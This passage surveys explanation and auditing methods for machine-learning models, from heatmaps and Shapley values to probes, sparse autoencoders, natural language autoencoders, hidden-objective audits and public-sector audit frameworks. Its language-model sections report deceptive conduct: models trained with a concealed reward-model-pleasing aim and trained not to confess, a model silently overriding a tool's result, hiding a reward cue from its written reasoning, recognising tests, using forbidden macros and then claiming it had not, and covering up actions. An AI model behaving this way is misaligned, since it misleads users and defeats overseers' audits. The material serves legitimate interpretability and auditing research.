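| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods were ineffective for people who did not know what to look for. This slightly overstates the case against heatmaps and TCAV, which lowered unwarned participants' rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without changing their rating of the sound one, but a rating of 3 would not stop a company from deploying a model.

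These explanation methods are therefore most useful for confirming a fault that the developer already suspects and can see in the input. The developer should explain cases that contain the suspected signal, look at the score for the class associated with it, and then add or remove the signal to see whether the output changes. This last step is essential because the explanations can give false alarms. The same step is used to calculate the spurious score, so a developer who can edit the signal may not need a heatmap.

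The evidence for tabular models is thinner. Each input has a name, so a developer can at least see a suspicious one, such as the version of the application form, in a list. But people may still miss the fault. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even when they could see its weights.

### How firms use explanations

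In interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, feature attribution was the most common type of explanation that developers used outside experiments, and Shapley values were its most common form. None of the organisations in the study had deployed an explanation of a model as a whole.

One company used heatmaps to check a system that detected drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth instead, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check the heatmaps for one video, but not for 100 million frames, and averaging the heatmaps produced nothing meaningful. When an insurer used influence functions, the same few unusual drivers kept appearing as influential for everyone, so the method was more useful for finding outliers than for explaining a customer's premium.

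Some of the firms' habits could lead them to trust explanations too much. At financial institutions that one company advised, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model used the same features a person would. This can catch an absurd model, but a faulty model can still pass if its explanation looks sensible. The same company was dissatisfied with LIME because its explanations did not match human intuition. That is a poor reason to reject a method, since a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. Organisations also treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. One researcher said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues noted that it was sometimes treated as a formality.

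### Searching for unknown faults

Recent work aims to free developers from having to guess the fault in advance. The 2022 study had briefly tried one such method, which divides images into segments and tests each as a concept. The method isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Newer methods have done better on other kinds of data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a method that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of a classifier's outputs and describes them in words. In tests with five planted signals, the classifiers learned to rely on four. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for the classifiers that had not learned a planted signal. This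 improves on the 2022 results because nobody had to name the sound first. But five planted signals are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a fault in practice, and sounds may be easier to describe than a slight blur.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches for faults in text classifiers and adds a check before the developer creates any altered texts. For example, a classifier of film reviews may treat the word "Oscar" as a sign of praise. To check this, the method collects negative reviews that contain the word and counts how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive. If the rate is higher than for reviews without the word, say 30% compared with 10%, and the difference is statistically significant, the next step is to test the word with altered reviews. The first check uses only real texts, so it avoids the risk that the classifier is just reacting to an unnatural edit. *Discovery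 and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes a similar approach to images. It maps the regions where a trained model may be relying on spurious signals, then alters them to see whether the model's performance changes.

After finding the signal, developers still have to repair the model. They can delete the suspect input, collect more varied data, or retrain the model with a penalty for relying on the signal. The best choice is not obvious, especially when they have few examples without the signal, as is common in medicine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares repair methods under these conditions, including recent explanation-based methods that nobody had tested comprehensively and independently. Until there is more evidence of this kind, a developer who has used an explanation to repair a model should rely on the retest,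 ideally with data from a new source, to tell whether the repair worked.

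## Explaining and auditing large language models

The models in these debugging experiments gave one label or score per case. A large language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, including the model's own. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an agent built on a language model, which reads the applicant's file, looks up her credit record and drafts the refusal letter. If the file has 2,000 words and the letter has 300, scoring the effect of each word in the file on each word in the letter gives 600,000 scores, not counting the effect of the letter's earlier words on its later ones. These scores also don't show what the agent worked out between reading the file and writing the letter, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

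Changing one word of a prompt at a time can miss the cause of a model's behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Its activations had represented the user as a Russian speaker before the model reached that word. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they later found prompts that had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.

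Most explanation methods for language models therefore start from the activations that each layer produces for each token.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one that detects lies, an auditor collects honest and dishonest answers, records the activations h from one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

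1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers. The direction w is much like a concept vector in TCAV. A probe needs very little computation, so a developer can run it continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, in real time and at scale. Goodfire is a company that sells interpretability tools.

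Like TCAV, a probe works only if the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. A probe can also pick up information that is in the activations but doesn't affect the output. To check for this, the auditor can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recounts. The leading explanation was that networks run out of neurons and have to fold unrelated concepts together. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate them again by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

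ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. A common form of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second pushes most of the a's to zero. A person or another language model then names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For the refusal letter, the active features might be "debt", "formal letter" and "bad news".

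The feature names are interpretations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the list of features can have unpredictable gaps. If no feature represents the concept that matters, the auditor sees nothing unusual.

### Tracing one feature's influence on another

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the answer. An attribution graph estimates this in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at each token.
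2. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. Keep the strongest links and draw them as a graph from the prompt to the output.
4. Test the account by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate a false report by Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The model had calculated the answer before calling the tool, and then reported that answer instead of the tool's. Scores for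 the words of the question could not have shown this, because 491 was not in the question.

### Translating activations into text

Reading features and graphs takes time and expertise, but newer tools turn activations into words. The simplest are "lenses", which show the words that a middle layer's activations point towards. The Jacobian lens does this with a single linear calculation at each layer, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly by discarding noisy positions.

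An activation oracle answers questions in full sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study:

1. Run the original model on some text and copy its activations from one layer.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with placeholder tokens in front of it.
3. Add the copied activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, rescaled to match them in size.
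4. Let the oracle write an answer.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the original model had received or which words came just before the activation. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle had not been trained on models with secrets, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every rival method, including ones that only used prompts. But its answers are often wrong and seldom indicate uncertainty.

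The question can also prompt a false answer. If an auditor asks whether the bank's agent represented the applicant as dishonest, the oracle may produce a plausible "yes" that depends little on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by ten points.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need a question. It consists of two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

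‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. A description earns a high reward if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, because without this step some runs produced garbled text. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

That formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. A more direct test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations,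 and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many falsehoods, and further training did not reduce them. For a text about Korean royal records, an NLA correctly described the theme but named a source the text did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers based these rules on claims about the text, because they cannot check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way.

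The method also takes a lot of computation. Most of the training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and the finished NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve transcripts that long.

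### An audit of a model with a planted aim

As with debugging, researchers test these tools on models with planted faults. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim and challenged teams to find it. During training, a second AI model, called the reward model, scores a language model's answers. The audited model's secret aim was to do whatever it believed the reward model would score highly, even if this made its answers worse for users.

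Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues planted the aim in two stages. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

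*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a language model without knowing its aim, and three of them discovered the aim. The difference was how much access they had to the model and its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts a team that had the weights and training data and succeeded with the team that could only query the model and failed.

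This is good evidence that an auditor with full access can find a hidden aim, but weaker evidence for explanation methods, because access to the training data was so useful by itself. The invented documents in that data described the preferences the model was exploiting, so anyone who found them had most of the answer.

Later work with AI agents as auditors supports this reading. In 2025, agents succeeded with an SAE whose own training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may partly work as an elaborate search engine for incriminating text. In their 2026 experiment, agents that could search only the first-stage training data often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse because they spent most of their time searching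 it.

NLAs helped when the agents had no access to the training data, which was the harder case. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models. SAEs trained on generic data did not reliably help, whether or not the agents had the training data. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd behaviors.

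This success comes with two qualifications. The researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept, and NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the 2025 experiment's marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the original scheme undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the tools they were testing.

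### Comparing tools on 56 models

Testing tools on a model with one planted aim cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess. The milder form of this training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

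The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each pair of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in generated batches | No | 58.0% |
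| Prompts to write the user's next message, in generated batches | No | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, in generated batches | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the batches | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one of these, the generated batch, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads all the answers. One model under test gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. But when this model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

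Whether internal tools beat ordinary chat depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

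The agent sometimes failed to use evidence it had. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. A more capable auditor might reduce both problems, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

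Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. On one model that criticised proposed AI laws, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, although it succeeded in 15 with two of the batch tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that single neurons could help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

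For most hidden behaviours, an auditor should begin with large and varied batches of prompts. Internal tools are worth adding when a model may behave well whenever it detects a test, because more prompts might only produce more good behaviour. The planted behaviours are narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they may be easier to find than faults that emerge from ordinary training.

### The model's written reasoning as an explanation

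Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This could suit the refused applicant because it is in plain language and needs no special tools. But it is more output from the same model, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer.

Researchers can detect such an omission in an experiment if they control the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. With no other instructions, it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. NLA descriptions did mention it. The researchers then edited these descriptions to say that even numbers would earn a penalty. When they steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, it gave odd numbers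 much more often. However, the setting was artificial, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the result did not seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

A similar problem in real audits is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. One safety test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is why it declined, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real office.

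To see how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They compared this with what the model had written:

| Responses by Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions where the NLA indicated awareness | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Tests where the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5% of responses | 10 of 16 |
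| Of those 10, tests where the model never wrote that it was being tested | 7 |
| Tests where the model wrote this in more than 5% of responses | 1 of 16 |

Both coding sessions were about designing tests, so the false alarms were understandable. The measure also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. But it is only a relative measure. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, because 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long answer. The measure also does not show that awareness changed the answer.

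Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report it published with the model, has a stricter measure. An investigator with internal tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The shares that scored at least 6 appear in cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

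| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show how often the written reasoning left out the awareness. The same post criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

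The written record may also be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the bank's agent can assess an application without writing down the steps, the reasons in its log are weaker evidence of why it refused.

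### What developers now do with these tools

Anthropic already inspects a model's internals before releasing it. The audit of Opus 4.6 included the investigations of the Russian answers and the false tool report. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros (short stored programs) in one task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The model did not explain why in its written output, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

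Interpretability researchers have narrowed their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

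Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The published results on NLAs suggest that this is because the descriptions can be false. An investigator can check a description against the transcript or the training data and discard it if it is false, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Russian answers. A monitor covering many conversations leaves much less time for such checks.

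Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputes that full explanation is so far off. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. He attributes the muddled neurons in one influential image model to fixable design problems and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, though he calls his account a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap offer partial support from language models. They selected neurons by reading what activates them, and these neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did. Probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, usually did better still, so a developer who already knows what to look for would normally use one.

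## Using explanations in an audit of someone else's system

An outside auditor who doubts an explanation often can't retrain the model or look at its data, as a developer can, and depends on the firm under audit for documents, data and answers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) therefore separates explainability from auditability, a system's capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance. Auditability depends on documentation, logs and traceable data, so a model that nobody can explain may still be auditable.

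The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on such audits in 2020 and updated it in 2023. Germany's office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing these algorithms in public administration. The offices drew on pilot audits, experience with ordinary software projects, and research.

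### The steps of an audit

The white paper includes a catalogue of questions for auditors. An audit of the bank's credit model along these lines could have seven steps:

1. Set the criteria, such as the largest acceptable difference between men and women in how often the model rejects people who would have repaid.
2. Agree on access, including which documents, data and logs the bank will hand over and whether the auditor may query the model or see its weights.
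3. Draw a sample of past borrowers whom the bank did not use for training, with enough from small groups to compare them.
4. Test the outcomes by comparing error rates between groups.
5. Explain the suspicious cases, for example by changing one fact at a time.
6. Report the findings in enough detail for the bank to reproduce them.
7. Follow up by repeating the tests after the bank has repaired the model.

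Explanation methods mainly help with the fifth step. Much of the rest is ordinary auditing. In the summary *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist of Norway's audit office, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. Auditors don't need specialist knowledge to ask these questions, but they do need it to test the model. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, lists common programming languages and cloud services among the things auditors need to understand. Beckstrom also recommends training other models for comparison, which would show whether a hard-to-explain model was worth choosing.

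Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, used the white paper to assess four government AI systems. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* sets out the questions, most of which concern documentation, data, responsibilities and monitoring. One question is whether the algorithm is explainable and whether the agency tried to balance explainability against performance. The auditors scored each answer 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and converted the total for each ethical principle into a percentage.

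These percentages can hide a serious failure. The framework has six questions on equal treatment, and one of them is whether the data and model cause discrimination. A system that discriminated but had high ratings on the other five would score 83%. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level", partly because a low rating may be good enough for some systems. The scores are therefore better for finding gaps than for passing or failing a system.

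To assess fairness, the Norwegian auditors compared errors between groups, such as how many women and men a system wrongly selected for a check. They did not accept the absence of gender from the inputs as proof of equal treatment, because other inputs can stand in for it. To investigate a difference, the framework suggests either changing only the gender in a person's record and running the model again, or looking for a counterfactual explanation. Correlated inputs complicate the first test, because the changed record can still list a vocational education typical of the person's original gender.

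Riksrevisjonen's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* concluded that agencies followed the ethical principles to varying degrees and needed better controls. A single audit cannot show whether they improve. In its financial audits, the office follows up on old findings, and its *Annual report to the Storting on financial auditing 2024* lists eight earlier cases that it checked again and closed. Models also change after an audit. The white paper's five offices and Brazil's have produced a newer catalogue, which covers change control and monitoring in live use, according to the NAO's *AI auditing tool*.

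The fifth step is harder if the auditor can only submit applications and read the answers. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, ran an exercise on this problem in June and July 2021. Four lenders trained credit-risk models, and participants had to explain them with only black-box access (Dupont, 2022, *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*).

### What an honest explanation saves

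An honest explanation can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, and *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates by how much. In its setup, an auditor wants to find out whether a particular input, such as postcode, ever changes a bank's decision. The auditor knows what type of model the bank uses but not its details. When the auditor submits an application, the bank truthfully returns the decision and an explanation produced by a method they agreed on beforehand.

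Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision.

With a linear model and a counterfactual explanation, one query is enough. Suppose the model has three inputs on comparable scales: income, debt and the past repayment rate in the applicant's postcode. Their weights are 2, −1 and 1, and the bank lends if the total score is above zero. The applicant scores −3. The shortest route to zero, measured in a straight line, changes the inputs in proportion to their weights:

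3 / (2² + (−1)² + 1²) × (2, −1, 1) = 0.5 × (2, −1, 1) = (1, −0.5, 0.5)

This raises her score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3, which takes her to the cut-off. The third term, for postcode, is not zero. It would be zero for every applicant if the model ignored postcode, so the auditor can tell from this one query that the model uses it.

The result depends on how the bank measures distance. With a simple version of the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommended, the nearest counterfactual here would raise income by 1.5 and leave postcode unchanged, even though the model uses postcode. So an auditor has to specify both the straight-line distance and a search that can vary every input.

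Other explanations save the auditor far fewer queries in the worst case. An anchor explanation gives a range of cases that get the same decision, such as "refused whenever income is below £32,000 and debt is above £8,000". A truthful anchor may cover only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. For a decision tree, the bank can show the path of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case the auditor still has to explore the whole tree, so the number of queries grows with the tree's size.

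The average case is better. On one income dataset, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues ran each audit 1,000 times and compared decision paths with random testing:

| Dataset and input tested | Size of tree (nodes) | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
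| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

An auditor could often read linear models and decision trees directly if the bank disclosed them, so the savings matter when the bank keeps the model secret. Yadav and colleagues did not show that the savings extend to neural networks. An auditor who finds that a model uses postcode also still doesn't know how many people this affects or whether the bank has a good reason for it.

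### When the bank chooses the explanation

The audited firm may not be honest. Several studies surveyed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) show that developers can make a biased model produce innocent-looking explanations.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that a bank could mislead an auditor without any such deception. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where a developer wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan, where the bank wants an explanation that is hard to contest. They also argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, only different ways to summarise what the model does. If several explanations are defensible, the bank can choose the one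 that suits it.

Their experiments on a standard set of German credit records found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so there are many explanations to choose from. Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. Two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

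If the two sides agree on a method in advance, as Yadav and colleagues assume, the bank loses some of this freedom. It could no longer switch from SHAP to LIME after seeing the results, but it would still choose the model, and for SHAP it might also choose the population used as the baseline. Bordt and colleagues expect models that people can read directly to leave less room for manipulation, though they knew of no research that tested this.

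An auditor can check an explanation even if no explanation is uniquely right. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan, an auditor can submit her application with that income and see whether it is approved. All 100 counterfactuals could pass this check, but the auditor can't learn from the one the bank picked what the other 99 would have revealed, for example that a different postcode would also have been enough.

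Bordt and colleagues also argue that the bank's explanations are redundant if an examiner is able to check them. Checking an explanation against the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that could test the decisions for discrimination directly. Access to the source code and training data doesn't make the explanations useful either, because there is still no correct explanation to compare them with.

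The XAudit results are a partial reply, since an honest counterfactual can replace hundreds of queries. However, checking whether an explanation is honest can use up the queries it saves. To confirm an anchor's claimed precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 18,400 queries under the guarantee that Yadav and colleagues use, compared with the 600 for random pairs. They advise auditors to do without anchors if the firm is likely to lie. Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, because a single query shows whether the decision changes. But to test whether a nearer case would also have changed it, the auditor has to sample the cases in between, and for some types of model a complete check is computationally hard.

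A different objection is that testing outcomes can miss unfair reasoning. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, such as race. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one. Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference, which could matter as soon as their debts rose. The survey still concludes that post hoc explanations cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. But they can expose a model's use of race, as the counterfactuals that changed law students' race did.

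Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their argument is therefore a strong one against relying on explanations that the bank supplies, but it does not rule out an auditor's independent search for counterfactuals.

### Detecting misleading explanations

Rawal and colleagues developed AXE, a measure for checking feature attributions. Suppose the bank's explanation ranks income and debt as the two most important inputs to a refusal. The auditor ignores the other inputs, finds the people in the data whose incomes and debts are most similar to the applicant's, and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about her. The auditor repeats this for many applicants, and the explanations score well if the predictions are usually right. If the model decides by sex instead, people with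 similar incomes and debts will get different decisions, and the explanations will score badly.

AXE uses only real cases. Many other checks alter the inputs and see how the model's output changes, so a model's odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs can distort their results too. In tests by Rawal and colleagues, AXE detected the misleading explanations 100% of the time.

That result is encouraging, but it covers one known kind of deception on tabular data. AXE also measures which inputs predict the model's decisions, and an input can predict them without the model using it. In the earlier example where everyone on a low income lived in a high-default postcode, the model used only income. AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named postcode instead, because postcode predicts every decision as well as income does. A low score is a reason for an auditor to distrust the bank's explanation,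 but a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

AXE also needs the model's real decisions about many people. If the bank sends the auditor altered decisions, both AXE and a direct comparison of groups will give wrong results.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments on what resources an auditor needs. They trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to do the auditor's work on three tasks, and varied three resources:

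- Access started with the model's final answer, then added the numerical scores or word probabilities behind it, and then its hidden layers, working back from the output.
- Data was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor could use.
- Compute was the size of the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits, to see how much of one resource could replace another.

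The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's responses and estimated the gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the second task, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input than the one the auditor submitted. The probe took one query and its reported response as input and predicted whether the response was genuine. The team used 1,500 small classifiers and made the false responses plausible by taking them from similar inputs that led to the opposite decision.

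The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe's training data were conversations in which the model classified a statement as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misclassified a statement that it classified correctly without that instruction. The probe's input included the user's question and the reply but not the instructions.

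For the last two tasks, the results are AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Resource added | Fairness gap | Altered responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | AUC rose by about 0.19 in total | First hidden layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each |
| Data | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
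| Compute | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Data and compute mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. With 100 queries and a large probe, access to the model's internals added little.

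Access mattered most for detecting altered responses. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than chance, however much data or compute it had. Adding the numerical score raised its AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. The auditor could then notice that the internal numbers did not fit the application submitted. Even with full access, the average AUC was only about 0.69.

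An auditor who doesn't trust the bank has to estimate the fairness gap and also check that the bank's answers are genuine. Many queries will give a good estimate only if the answers are genuine, and yes-or-no answers alone were not enough to check this in the probe.

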